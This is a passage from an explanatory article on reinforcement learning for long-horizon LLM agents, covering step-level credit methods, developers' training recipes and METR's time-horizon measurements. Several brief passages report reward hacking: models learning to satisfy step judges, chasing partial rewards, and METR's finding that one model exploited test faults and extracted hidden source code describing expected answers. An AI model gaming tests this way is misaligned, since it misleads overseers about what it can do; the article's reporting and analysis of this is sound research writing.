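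HCAPO departs slightly from the true hindsight ratio by dividing each action's probability in hindsight by the average for the whole attempt, rather than by the action's probability beforehand. An agent standing in front of a microwave with an apple is likely to open it whether or not the outcome is known, so the true ratio for that action is close to 1. If the action's probability in hindsight is 95 per cent and the average is 70 per cent, HCAPO gives it a ratio of about 1.36.

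The 7-billion-parameter model trained with HCAPO still succeeded on 91.4 per cent of ALFWorld tasks, 13.8 points more than with GRPO. But GiGPO had already reached 90.8 per cent, so most of the gain seems to come from having some form of step-level credit rather than from hindsight. WebShop attempts, successful or not, shortened from about 7.8 steps with GRPO to 5.8 with HCAPO, which suggests that training removed some useless actions.

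*GraphHCA* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) avoids the extra reading. By Bayes' rule, the hindsight ratio equals the chance of success after the action divided by the chance before it. In the example, this is 75/25, or 3 again. If every action has a predictable effect and the chance of success depends only on the current situation, training needs only one number for each situation, the chance of success from there.

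GraphHCA estimates these numbers in three steps:

1. It merges the eight attempts at a task into one map, on which each situation appears once.
2. It works backwards from the successes and failures. The value of a situation is the average value of the situations that followed it, reduced by 5 per cent for each step.
3. The credit for an action is the change in the logarithm of this value. In the example, ignoring the 5 per cent reduction, going to the microwave gets +1.10 and the other actions get −0.69.

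The method then standardises the credit among the actions taken from the same situation and adds it to the GRPO weight. An action in a failed attempt can earn positive credit if it led to a situation from which another attempt succeeded.

This is in effect a value function computed by counting instead of by training a network. It takes about 0.06 per cent of the training time, and with the 1.5-billion-parameter model it reached GRPO's final success rate in about a third as many training steps. But it depends on recurring situations as much as GiGPO does.

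### Mixing the two kinds of credit

GRPO's weight is crude but always available. A step-level weight is more specific, but it may rest on only two or three comparisons, and two situations that look identical may have different histories. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes GACA, which mixes the two weights in proportions that vary from step to step.

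The share of step-level credit depends on how surprising the model's response was, judged by the probabilities it gave to its own tokens. If c is the surprise at one step divided by the average for the attempt, the share is 0.5 + 0.25c, capped at 1. A response of average surprise gets 75 per cent step-level credit, and one twice as surprising gets 100 per cent. The idea is that surprising responses tend to occur where the agent had a real choice.

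The experiments include useful controls, all with the 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld.

| Credit used in training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Whole episode only | 85.9% |
| Single steps only | 84.6% |
| Half of each | 93.1% |
| GACA | 96.9% |
| GACA, with the proportions shuffled among steps | 88.5% |

Mixing helped a good deal, even in fixed proportions. The further gain from varying the proportions is less certain, because it amounts to about five of the 128 test tasks and GACA's figure comes from one training run, measured at the point where the model did best on those same tasks.

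The score for whole-episode credit also raises doubts about the other comparisons. Whole-episode credit reached 86 per cent here, about what GiGPO achieved in the earlier work, but other papers report only about 71 to 73 per cent for GRPO, which is nearly the same method, with this model on this test. The controls could train for up to 300 updates, twice as many as in GraphHCA's experiments, and their scores are from the best point in training. So some of the advantage of step-level credit may be faster learning rather than a better final agent. That is a smaller claim, though faster learning is still valuable when each episode takes a day.

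### Credit from the model's own judgement

Researchers can also reward individual steps. In one experiment on mathematics problems, a reward model trained on human judgements of each step did better than one trained only on final answers. But the step-by-step model needed 800,000 human labels, according to *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents. Few developers could pay for that many labels for every new kind of task, so much of the later work uses a model to produce the rewards.

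Training on a judge's assessments of single steps is risky, because a model can learn to satisfy the judge without doing the task better. The survey describes a method that checks the judgements in other ways, because reward models without such a check tend to favour steps that merely look plausible. If a model judges its own steps, training can also teach it to be too lenient.

Yin and colleagues, at Meta, try to limit this risk by checking the model's judgement against results. Their method, Self-Credit, uses compaction, in which an agent summarises its own earlier work so that it can continue beyond its context window. Each summary has to cite the earlier turns that supplied important evidence. The method then compares the citations across all the attempts at the same question, treating two searches as the same if they found mostly the same documents:

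- If at least two successful attempts cite a turn and no failed one does, it gets extra positive credit.
- If both successful and failed attempts cite it, it gets the ordinary GRPO weight.
- If at least two failed attempts cite it and no successful one does, it gets extra blame.

A model that cites everything gains little from this, because turns that successful and failed attempts have in common get no bonus.

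On BrowseComp-Plus, the 32-billion-parameter model answered 47 per cent of questions correctly with Self-Credit and 37 per cent with SUPO, which uses compaction but gives every turn the same credit. The gain over SUPO was therefore about 10 points, and with the 8-billion-parameter model it was 8.5 points. The larger model scored 33 per cent with GRPO, but that comparison exaggerates the benefit of better credit, because the GRPO agent had no compaction and stopped after about 13 turns, while the Self-Credit agent continued for about 39.

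The test has only 83 questions, so 10 points is about eight questions. But the controls support the explanation. With random citations, Self-Credit's scores fell to 39 and 33 per cent, close to SUPO's. Without the extra blame for repeated failures, they fell to 35 and 27 per cent, below SUPO's, so badly designed step-level credit can be worse than none. The smaller model trained without that blame also learned to keep searching instead of committing to an answer.

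### A simple method in a world of simulated apps

Chen and colleagues, at Apple, got good results without step-level credit. They trained an agent in AppWorld, a simulation of nine apps for everyday tasks such as email, payments and shopping. A typical request is to read messages from two friends, work out how much the user owes each of them for a trip, and send the money. The agent acts by writing short pieces of code, and had up to 40 turns per task in training.

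Their method, LOOP, makes six attempts at each task and compares each attempt's reward with the average of the other five. Every token in an attempt gets the same weight, as in GRPO. LOOP has no value function, and it omits the division by the standard deviation, which Chen and colleagues found unhelpful.

After training on only 24 scenarios, each with a few variants, a Qwen2.5-32B agent completed 9 percentage points more of the test tasks than OpenAI's o1, a much larger model that had not trained on the apps used in the tasks. The harder test set included apps that the agent had not seen in training.

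The agent also learned good habits that nobody had rewarded directly. It looked up the apps' documentation about 60 per cent more often. It gave up after a failed command about a third as often, and it almost stopped writing that it was "assuming" something. It became much less likely to make up a placeholder password instead of looking up the real one.

Whole-episode credit could teach these habits despite being crude because an agent has many opportunities to check the documentation in every task. Each attempt provides little evidence, but the evidence accumulates quickly. A choice that comes up once per task, such as which database to use, would be much harder to learn this way. The reward was also more informative than a pass or fail, because it was the fraction of automated tests that the final result passed.

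LOOP shows that uniform credit can be good enough for tasks of up to 40 turns. Chen and colleagues did not compare LOOP with methods such as GiGPO, so better credit assignment might have improved the agent further or reduced the number of attempts needed.

### From tens of steps to thousands

The table compares the strongest step-level results with GRPO and with the best competing method that the same researchers tested.

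| Method | Test | Model size | GRPO | Best competitor | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAPO | ALFWorld | 7 billion | 77.6% | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| GraphHCA | ALFWorld | 1.5 billion | 71.1% | 91.0% | 95.7% |
| GraphHCA | WebShop | 1.5 billion | 64.1% | 81.3% | 81.3% |
| Self-Credit | BrowseComp-Plus | 32 billion | 33.3% | 41.4% | 47.0% |

These results are good evidence that better credit assignment makes training more effective, but much weaker evidence about long tasks. ALFWorld allows at most 50 steps, WebShop usually allows 15, and the Self-Credit agent took about 40 turns. The day-long programming task has 2,000 actions, 40 times the ALFWorld limit. Under the earlier quadratic estimate, training on it with uniform credit would take about 1,600 times as much computation as training on a 50-step task. If step-level credit removed all the extra noise, the factor would be only 40,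 but none of these experiments measures how much of that reduction is achievable.

The closest thing to such a measurement is a breakdown of the ALFWorld results by task type. Zhu and colleagues report that GraphHCA had its largest advantage over the best competing methods on the two types that take the most steps. On one of these, which involves handling two objects, the smaller model succeeded 96 per cent of the time with GraphHCA and 52 per cent with GRPO. On the simplest type, the rates were 100 and 88 per cent. This fits the idea that step-level credit matters more on longer tasks, but the simplest tasks also left much less room for improvement.

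*The Horizon Gap* covers papers up to July 2026, and its review of credit assignment describes no experiment that trained an agent on day-long tasks. It does describe long tests of already trained agents, such as a simulated vending-machine business that runs for more than 20 million tokens. The survey also found that SWE-bench, WebArena and OSWorld, three widely used agent benchmarks, don't include data on how long their tasks take people. This makes it hard to compare training results with METR's time horizons.

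One person classified the survey's papers, mostly with automatic rules. The survey also under-represents work that companies never publish as papers, so a lack of public experiments on day-long tasks is not evidence that nobody has trained on them.

Step-level credit also doesn't solve the other difficulty of long tasks, which is getting a first success. If all eight attempts fail, GraphHCA's map has no success to work back from, HCAPO multiplies its ratios by a reward of zero, and Self-Credit has only zero weights to adjust. The developer still needs a better starting model, easier tasks or partial rewards.

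### Whether this is still end-to-end training

Most of the methods in this section are the kind of trick that made Barak doubt whether long-horizon training would still be end to end, but they don't change where the reward comes from. In GraphHCA, a situation's value depends only on how often the complete task succeeded from there, and nobody tells the agent that heating the apple is progress. This is still end-to-end training because the whole system changes according to the final result.

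When an agent is rewarded for steps based on people's labels, it learns partly from their opinions of how to do the task. The same is true when it gets a bonus for reaching a subgoal that the developer chose, such as completing one block of a Sudoku puzzle. Training that combines these rewards with the final result is only partly end to end.

Some cases are less clear. GACA subtracts a small penalty for commands that the simulation can't carry out, and Self-Credit penalises badly formatted summaries. These penalties are outside signals about single steps, but they give the model very little information about how to do the task. Self-Credit also relies on the model itself to cite the turns that mattered, but these citations can only change the size of a turn's credit. Whether the credit is positive or negative depends on the final answer.

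## How developers say they trained long-running agents

The experiments on step-level credit used small models and tasks of about 50 steps or fewer. Companies train much larger models on longer tasks, and some publish their methods. Few developers disclose all four facts relevant to Barak's forecast: what they rewarded, how long the episodes were, what training came before reinforcement learning, and how much of the finished agent consists of separate parts.

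### OpenAI Five

OpenAI trained a system on very long episodes well before language models could act as agents. In April 2019 the system, OpenAI Five, beat the world champions at Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that a game lasts about 45 minutes and that the system acted 7.5 times a second. Each episode therefore had about 20,000 actions, ten times as many as the day-long programming task.

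The team rewarded winning as well as events such as killing an enemy hero or collecting resources, and subtracted whatever the other side earned. They chose these rewards at the start from their knowledge of the game, and found them important for successful training. The agent therefore had some reward to learn from for most actions long before the game ended.

Discounting also limited how far ahead rewards counted. If γ is the fraction of a reward's value left after each step of delay, Berner and colleagues measured how far ahead the agent looked with a simple formula:

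look-ahead = time per step / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.9993, the look-ahead was about three minutes, or 1,350 actions. At that setting, the reward for winning a 45-minute game was discounted to less than a millionth of its full value at the first action. A skilled agent won more often when the team continued training it with look-aheads of up to 6 to 12 minutes, although the gains shrank as the look-ahead grew. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) gives a γ equivalent to a look-ahead of 14 minutes, which discounts the final result to about 4 per cent of its full value at the start of the game.

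Twelve minutes is 5,400 actions, so OpenAI Five learned from rewards that were more actions away than any in the programming task. This is strong evidence against a general limit at a few thousand actions. But OpenAI Five had frequent rewards and a value function, and its game could run on thousands of machines at once.

Each action also took little computation, because the network had only 159 million parameters. A large language model may use tens of billions for every token and write hundreds of tokens per action. Even so, training took ten months and 770 petaflop/s-days of computation, or about 6.7 × 10²² operations. Much of that went into adapting the system as the game and the code changed. A second run on the final version took two months and a fifth of the computation, and won more than 98 per cent of its games against the original.

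OpenAI Five was trained almost end to end, but hand-written scripts chose which items to buy and controlled a few other parts of the game. The system could play only 17 of the 117 heroes.

### Reasoning models

OpenAI used large-scale reinforcement learning to train the reasoning that o1, a language model released in September 2024, writes before it answers. OpenAI published few details of the training. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, disclosed much more about DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025.

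R1-Zero, the companion model, went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning. Its rewards depended on whether the final answer was correct and in the required format. R1 first learned from a small set of worked examples, which made its reasoning easier to read, and then alternated between reinforcement learning and supervised training. An episode was a single answer of up to thousands of tokens, but the model used no tools and so got no feedback along the way.

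DeepSeek's researchers also tried process rewards and gave up on them. They found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. If another model judged the steps, R1 could learn to exploit that model's mistakes, and retraining the judge took extra work.

They had no more success with tree search, which AlphaZero used to look ahead. Text has far more possible continuations than a chess position. Limiting the number of continuations made the search manageable, but the model then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also needed a good value function, which was difficult to train.

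These reports describe what failed for one team, and defining steps is less of a problem for a programming agent that can run tests as it works. But they go against the expectation that rewards would have to come at short intervals, since the simpler outcome reward was what worked for reasoning over thousands of tokens.

*Scaling to Long Horizons* (Taylor and Taylor, 2026), a talk by the founders of the London company General Reasoning, describes earlier, unpublished work on Llama 2 at Meta. The team continued the model's pre-training on mathematics and science, then used PPO with checkable rewards and a value function that started from a model trained to judge final answers. Scores rose, but unlike the later R1 and o1, the model did not learn to reflect on its work or backtrack. Ross Taylor attributes the difference to better base models, more computation for reinforcement learning and longer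 contexts. Llama 2 could process only about 4,000 tokens, which left little room to reflect or backtrack.

### Search agents rewarded for the final answer

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, made the most direct case for training agents end to end. Its *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) describes an agent that answers difficult questions by searching the web, reading pages and running code. The agent takes 23 steps on average and visits more than 200 web addresses per task. Moonshot AI rewarded it for its final answer, and reports that its score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, rose from 8.6 to 26.9 per cent almost entirely through this training.

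Moonshot considered the two obvious alternatives. In a workflow of separate agents with assigned roles, developers have to rewrite the instructions whenever the model or its tools change. Supervised training needs good examples, which are hard to produce for long tasks. The company preferred to let one model learn planning, searching and tool use together, and cited OpenAI's deep research, a similar product, as an earlier success. This is nearly the opposite of what Barak expected developers to do, although Moonshot's tasks are much shorter than a day of programming.

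Moonshot made one change to the outcome reward, to favour short solutions. In a successful episode of T steps, step i gets the reward multiplied by γ^(T − i). Moonshot does not give the value of γ, but if it were 0.95, the first action would get 32 per cent of the reward after a 23-step success and 8 per cent after a 50-step success. Early decisions in long episodes would then have less influence on training, which is a disadvantage if those decisions matter most.

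The longest episodes were much longer than 23 steps. Thaki Cloud's *Complete Analysis of Moonshot AI Kimi-Researcher*, a secondary summary, mentions more than 70 searches and hundreds of thousands of tokens. That token count is not far from the million per episode that Ord assumed in his estimate for agents.

Developers can add parts to a system after training it end to end, as they did with ASearcher, another search agent. *Unlocking Long-Horizon Agentic Search with Large-Scale End-to-End RL* reports that ASearcher learned with only basic search tools and scored 58.1 on GAIA, the set of research questions. The researchers then gave it a second model to summarise pages and combined the answers from 16 parallel attempts, and its score rose to 71.8 with no further training. The system might therefore be called modular or end to end, depending on whether someone is describing the finished system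 or only its training.

### Training agents to summarise their own work

A search agent that keeps every page it reads can run out of context within ten steps. Kimi-Researcher avoided this by keeping important information and discarding unneeded documents, which allowed episodes of more than 50 steps. In an early test, a model trained this way took 30 per cent more steps and performed better.

In compaction, an agent continues from a summary that it writes itself. In November 2025 OpenAI described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, as its first model natively trained to work across several context windows in this way. It reported that the model had worked on some tasks for more than 24 hours in internal tests. OpenAI did not disclose what it rewarded or how long the training episodes were, so the 24-hour figure is weak evidence of the horizon in training.

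Taylor and Taylor recommend using reinforcement learning for both the task and the summaries. If an agent's summary leaves out why it chose a database, the agent may undo the choice 500 actions later and fail. An outcome reward makes such omissions less likely, because the model writes the summary and the reward trains those tokens too. But training the summaries this way also makes credit assignment harder, because a few sentences written hours earlier may have decided the result.

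Chengxi Taylor guesses that a mathematician's years of work on Fermat's Last Theorem might amount to tens of billions of tokens, while a current context window holds about a million. An agent would have to summarise its work at least 10,000 times to get through 10 billion tokens, and any detail left out of a summary would be lost unless the agent had saved it elsewhere. She suggests letting agents keep notes in files and search their earlier work. Developers have to be careful with stored results, though, because an agent might copy an old answer when the task was meant to test its reasoning.

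### A trained coordinator with frozen helpers

The best evidence for Barak's forecast also comes from Moonshot, which released Kimi K2.5 less than a year after Kimi-Researcher. The model can work alone or as an "agent swarm", in which a coordinating agent splits a task among helpers that work in parallel. A swarm can have up to 100 helpers and make up to 1,500 tool calls, according to Moonshot's *Kimi K2.5* announcement.

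Moonshot trained only the coordinator. The helpers are copies of the model from earlier in training, with fixed parameters. The technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), cites credit assignment and unstable training as the two reasons for not training the helpers. Whether the final answer is correct doesn't show which helpers did well. Moonshot therefore treated each helper's output as outside information, like a web page, and gave credit only to the coordinator's decisions.

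This shortens the horizon considerably. In one web-search test, Moonshot limited the coordinator to 15 steps and each helper to 100. Even if a swarm made all 1,500 tool calls, the coordinator would make only 15 decisions. Moonshot's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* describes a later version, built on Kimi K2.6, with up to 300 helpers and 4,000 steps, in which the coordinator still handles 15 steps.

The coordinator's reward had three parts:

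- a reward for creating helpers, because early in training the coordinator tended to do everything itself;
- a reward for subtasks that the helpers finished, because otherwise it could earn the first reward by creating helpers with nothing useful to do;
- a reward for the result of the whole task.

Moonshot gradually reduced the first two rewards to zero during training, so that by the end only the result of the whole task counted. The coordinator learned how to divide work by being rewarded when the division succeeded. Neither Barak nor his critics had described quite this approach.

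Accuracy improved moderately. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, K2.5 scored 60.6 per cent alone, 74.9 per cent when it could discard old context, and 78.4 per cent as a swarm. Most of the gain therefore came from better handling of context. The swarm's main advantage was speed, finishing large searches up to 4.5 times faster. Convenience may explain this design as well as the difficulty of long-horizon training does.

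Before training K2.5 on outcome rewards, Moonshot continued pre-training its predecessor, Kimi K2, on about 15 trillion tokens of text and images. Moonshot then mid-trained the model on sequences that grew from about 32,000 to 262,000 tokens, and followed this with supervised training on answers from several earlier models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* describes how the predecessor was also trained on artificial experience, with simulated users and thousands of real and invented tools across hundreds of subject areas. K2.5 had therefore already been trained on many examples of agents at work when it began learning from outcome rewards, which is consistent with Millidge's account of mid-training.

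### Rewards from many environments

Other developers apply reinforcement learning to many kinds of task. NVIDIA reports that it trained Nemotron 3 Super, an open model, on 37 datasets with 21 verifiers (programs that score the model's attempts). The training generated about 1.2 million episodes, which is less than a quarter of the number R1-Zero used and about 1/80,000 of the 100 billion steps in Barak's estimate for a model that learns from scratch.

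If each of those 1.2 million episodes lasted a day, they would add up to about 3,300 years of work, far less than the 270 million years that Barak's estimate implies. A developer running 10,000 copies at once could finish them in four months, though this would be expensive.

NVIDIA advises developers to start with a pass-or-fail reward and to add partial rewards only if they measure real progress. Its example for a programming agent gives 0.1 for choosing the right tool, 0.2 for a valid intermediate result, 0.3 for passing some of the tests and 1 for completing the task. An agent could collect 0.6 without completing the task, and if there are too many partial rewards, it may learn to pursue them instead. NVIDIA also recommends reinforcement learning for behaviour that a model already gets right some of the time, which agrees with the theory on pass rates.

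### Learning from recordings of long tasks

A developer can also avoid the credit-assignment problem by training the model to imitate long attempts token by token. In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) used this method, without reinforcement learning, to train TerminalHorizon-27B, an agent that operates a computer through the command line.

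They put most of their effort into making tasks that needed a long attempt. An AI system researched a professional problem and built a task around it, with files, tools and hidden tests. A second agent that had not seen the solution then tried the task. If it could skip part of the intended work, for example because the files already contained a function it was supposed to write, the system rebuilt the task. Once a task was accepted, the system added new requirements that depended on earlier results.

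Zou and colleagues had a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, attempt each of the 1,535 tasks twice, and kept 2,852 of the recordings. Those recordings averaged 53 turns, compared with 4 to 16 for the other datasets they examined. After training on the 2,852 recordings, Qwen3.5-27B scored 55.8 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks, up from 41.6 per cent.

RST-27B, an agent trained from the same base model on about 327,000 recordings, scored 49.4 per cent. Its recordings were shorter, at around 11 turns each, but contained roughly 23 times as many turns in total. The comparison suggests that long recordings are more useful per turn, but does not prove it, because the two datasets also differed in their tasks and perhaps in the model that made the recordings.

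Many of the recordings may show failed attempts. The stronger model passed 50 per cent of the time in a sample of 100 tasks, but Zou and colleagues kept 93 per cent of all attempts. If the pass rate was similar across the full set, at least 46 per cent of the training examples ended in failure. The trained model may have learned mainly how to organise a long piece of work, including when to check results or change the plan.

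One of their case studies supports this. The agent had 12 hours to combine several views of a scene into a single three-dimensional model. The original Qwen model stopped after 12 minutes because it rated its score on its own measure as good enough. TerminalHorizon-27B kept experimenting, found that its measure missed surfaces visible only from other angles, and finished with a hidden score 27 per cent higher. The trained agent did learn to continue past the point where the original stopped, though a few selected cases cannot show how often this happens.

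Training on shorter recordings can work better. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* found that agents trained on the first 12,000 tokens of each recording solved 29 Terminal-Bench tasks on average, compared with 26 for those trained on 16,000, and took 30 per cent less time to train. Long recordings gave better results when training began with short openings and then used only the continuations to which the model already assigned the highest probability, which raised the number of successful attempts from 110 to 126.

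Imitation also depends on a teacher that can already do long tasks to some extent. Imitation can pass that ability on with few resources, but someone has to produce the first capable teacher by other means. So TerminalHorizon is good evidence that a developer can avoid end-to-end reinforcement learning for a particular agent, but weaker evidence that the whole field could avoid it.

### Episodes that outlast the model that started them

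Long episodes cause a scheduling problem that is mostly separate from the cost of computation. While an agent works on a task, training on other episodes keeps changing the model. By the time the agent finishes, the version that chose its actions is out of date, and those actions may be a poor guide to what the current version should do.

Berner and colleagues at OpenAI trained agents to play Dota 2, in which a game could last two hours. At first the system waited for each game to finish before sending the data for training, so the data could come from a version of the model thousands of updates old. They found that training on it was often useless or harmful. They switched to sending the data in pieces of 256 actions, about 34 seconds of play, and used a value function to estimate the rewards from the rest of the game. They also found that reusing the same data two or three times could halve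 the speed of learning. A developer who has run a day-long episode may therefore gain little by training on it again.

In Taylor and Taylor's experience, language models usually tolerate a delay of up to eight training steps. OpenAI Five apparently tolerated more, since its training slowed markedly at a delay of about eight published versions, each covering 32 updates. The limit probably depends on the size of the updates.

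Suppose the limit is eight and the programming agent needs 24 hours per episode. The developer can then make only one update every three hours, so 1,000 updates would take 125 days and R1-Zero's 8,000 would take nearly three years. Buying more computers would allow more episodes per update, but not more frequent updates. If Millidge is right that a few hundred updates can be enough, training would take a month or two, which a large developer could accept.

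With a value function, training can use an estimate instead of waiting for the episode to end. According to Chengxi Taylor, this keeps expensive processors busy when they might otherwise sit idle while agents finish their work, but it also trains any systematic error in the value function into the model. The robot experiments by Park and colleagues showed how such errors can build up over a long horizon.

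To deal with a related problem when training K2.5, Moonshot ignored any token whose probability differed too much between the program that generated the episode and the one that calculated the update. *Kimi K2.5* describes this as essential for stable training on long tasks with many tool calls.

### Tasks that developers cannot replay

All of these recipes require the model to be able to attempt the same task many times. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast), Patel argues that being able to repeat a task matters as much as being able to check the result. He calls a task "grindable" if a developer can run many attempts in parallel in a simulator that always starts from the same state. Programming is grindable because a thousand agents can each have an identical copy of the software.

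Patel's example of a task that is easy to check but hard to practice repeatedly is shopping online. Anyone can tell whether the right item arrived, but Amazon would soon block a thousand agents that kept trying the same checkout. Developers can have agents practice on copies of popular websites instead. Building these copies takes a lot of work, although Patel expects AI systems to get better at it. He thinks the difficulty of practicing such tasks partly explains why AI systems improved more slowly at using computers than at programming.

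Other tasks have no obvious simulator. An agent that runs a business or an election campaign changes the world as it works, and the developer cannot reset the world and let it try again. The result may also take months or years. Patel argues that the developer cannot vary one action a thousand times to see which choice made the difference, so a policy gradient would have too little data even with unlimited computation.

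This explains the limits of direct training better than the number of steps does. OpenAI was able to train on Dota games with 20,000 actions each, while a political campaign might depend on a few dozen decisions and still be impractical to train on.

Patel says the large developers are betting that training on millions of checkable tasks will produce general skills that carry over to other tasks. He doubts this, partly because Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told him that models may get worse when people use them with longer contexts than they had in training. That remark concerns how much text a model can handle, so it is weak evidence about rewards. *Kimi K2.5* reports more relevant evidence that models trained under strict length limits often failed to make use of extra tokens when the limits were later relaxed.

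General Reasoning tested several leading models on a task closer to the ones Patel has in mind. In KellyBench, an agent starts with a simulated £100,000, builds statistical models and bets on a season of past Premier League football matches. Taylor and Taylor report that every model lost money on average. Chengxi Taylor blames training that concentrates on programming and other tasks with only one or two acceptable solutions, and says models get too little practice with uncertainty and with other people who have their own aims.

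The losses do not show that long horizons are the cause. Most human gamblers lose money too, and a model could fail at KellyBench because it predicts football matches badly. The task is also easier to replay than most real ones, since a small bet would not have changed the score of a past match. But only a few dozen past seasons exist, and a model trained on them repeatedly could memorize the results instead of learning how to bet.

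### What the recipes have in common

| System | What the developer rewarded | Episode length | Training before reinforcement learning | Separate parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five (2019) | Winning, plus events during the game | About 20,000 actions, up to two hours | None | Scripts for a few choices |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) | Correct answer and format | About 500 tokens at first, later about 9,000 | Pre-training | None |
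| Kimi-Researcher (2025) | Final answer, with a preference for short episodes | 23 steps on average, some over 50 | An internal Kimi model, details not disclosed | One model with managed context |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (2025) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | One model that summarises its own work |
| Kimi K2.5 swarm (2026) | Final result, with temporary rewards for delegating | Up to 1,500 tool calls in use | Pre-training, mid-training and supervised training | Trained coordinator, frozen helpers |
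| Nemotron 3 Super (2026) | Checks by 21 verifiers | Varies by task | Pre-training and supervised training | One model |
| TerminalHorizon-27B (2026) | Nothing, since it imitates a stronger model | 53 turns on average | No reinforcement learning in this recipe | One model |

Developers seem to combine different kinds of training, but the finished agent is usually a single model. They teach the model most of what it knows with feedback on every token, then train it on a comparatively small number of complete tasks to make it reliable. This is close to what Barak's critics expected when they proposed finishing with a small amount of end-to-end training.

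As Barak predicted, developers looked for ways to keep horizons short, and Moonshot's decision to freeze the helpers is almost exactly what he described. But he was wrong to expect that nobody would train on whole tasks, at least for tasks of tens of steps. For tasks that take a full day, none of the developers of these recipes reports using reinforcement learning with a reward only at the end.

Some developers may have trained agents end-to-end on long tasks without saying so. The companies with the most computation publish the least, and they have commercial reasons to keep a successful method to themselves. Those that do publish may use "end-to-end" loosely, because the term sounds impressive and can describe anything from a 20-step search to a year of work. To settle the matter, a developer would have to publish how long its training episodes were, when the rewards arrived, and how much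 worse the same model does when trained without the longest episodes.

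## What the growth in agents' task lengths shows

Developers rarely disclose how long their training episodes are, but METR publishes the length of the tasks their models can complete. That length grew about 200-fold from GPT-4 (March 2023) to Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Growth this fast would be surprising if teaching agents to do long tasks were unaffordable. But training on short tasks could also have produced it, so the growth alone does not show whether end-to-end training on long tasks is practical.

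### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. An AI model then attempts each task several times, and a program scores each attempt as a pass or fail.

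METR fits a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and h is the 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is one half. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and β is 0.6, the model should pass 78 per cent of half-hour tasks and 25 per cent of 24-hour tasks.

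The 80 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80 per cent, so it is not an independent measurement. Getting better at very long tasks can even shorten a model's 80 per cent horizon, because the curve becomes flatter.

METR chooses tasks that are hard to split into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour maths problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could do them in parallel. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem. This choice makes the results more relevant to the modular argument, which depends on how well long work divides into parts.

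### From 3.5 minutes to 16 hours

Most of the values below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
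| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 2026 | At least 16 hours |

From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizon doubled about every 196 days. Since 2024, it has doubled about every 89 days.

In March 2026 METR corrected an error that had made its fitted curves slightly too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 includes this correction, but the table's figures for earlier models do not.

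The larger problem is a shortage of long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the older suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range of the leading models' horizons in 2025. The newer suite has more, but none takes longer than 30 hours, and METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, people have completed only five under timed conditions. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates, and METR's analysis suggests that one estimate in five is wrong by more than a factor of four.

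In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR leaves out publicly available tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mostly reflects how few long tasks there are. A rough correction for errors in the task lengths lowers the estimate further, to 5 hours 20 minutes. Even that is about 90 times GPT-4's horizon, so the growth is real, although its exact size is uncertain.

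Cheating has since made time horizons even harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often exploited faults in the tests. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gives 71 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust.

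### What human working time leaves out

A 12-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. According to METR, agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. An agent four times as fast would finish a 12-hour task in three hours.

The time horizon is even less informative about how a model was trained. Two models could both have a 12-hour horizon even if one was trained on day-long episodes and the other only on episodes of ten minutes or less.

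The results also apply to a narrow range of work. In a note published by METR (2026), one of the method's main authors writes that time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because of poor perception. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when someone judges the work as a whole instead of running automated tests. The programming agent's code might pass every test and still be hard for anyone else to maintain.

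This is good evidence that the software series overstates progress on long tasks in general. According to the note, developers can also train on anything a program can score. METR would therefore have to build tasks more realistic than the developers' own training environments to avoid overestimating what models can do in real work.

### Four explanations for the growth

At least four changes could have lengthened time horizons, and they can occur together:

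- developers trained models on longer episodes;
- developers trained models on short episodes, and the skills carried over to longer tasks;
- base models improved, so agents made fewer mistakes before reinforcement learning began;
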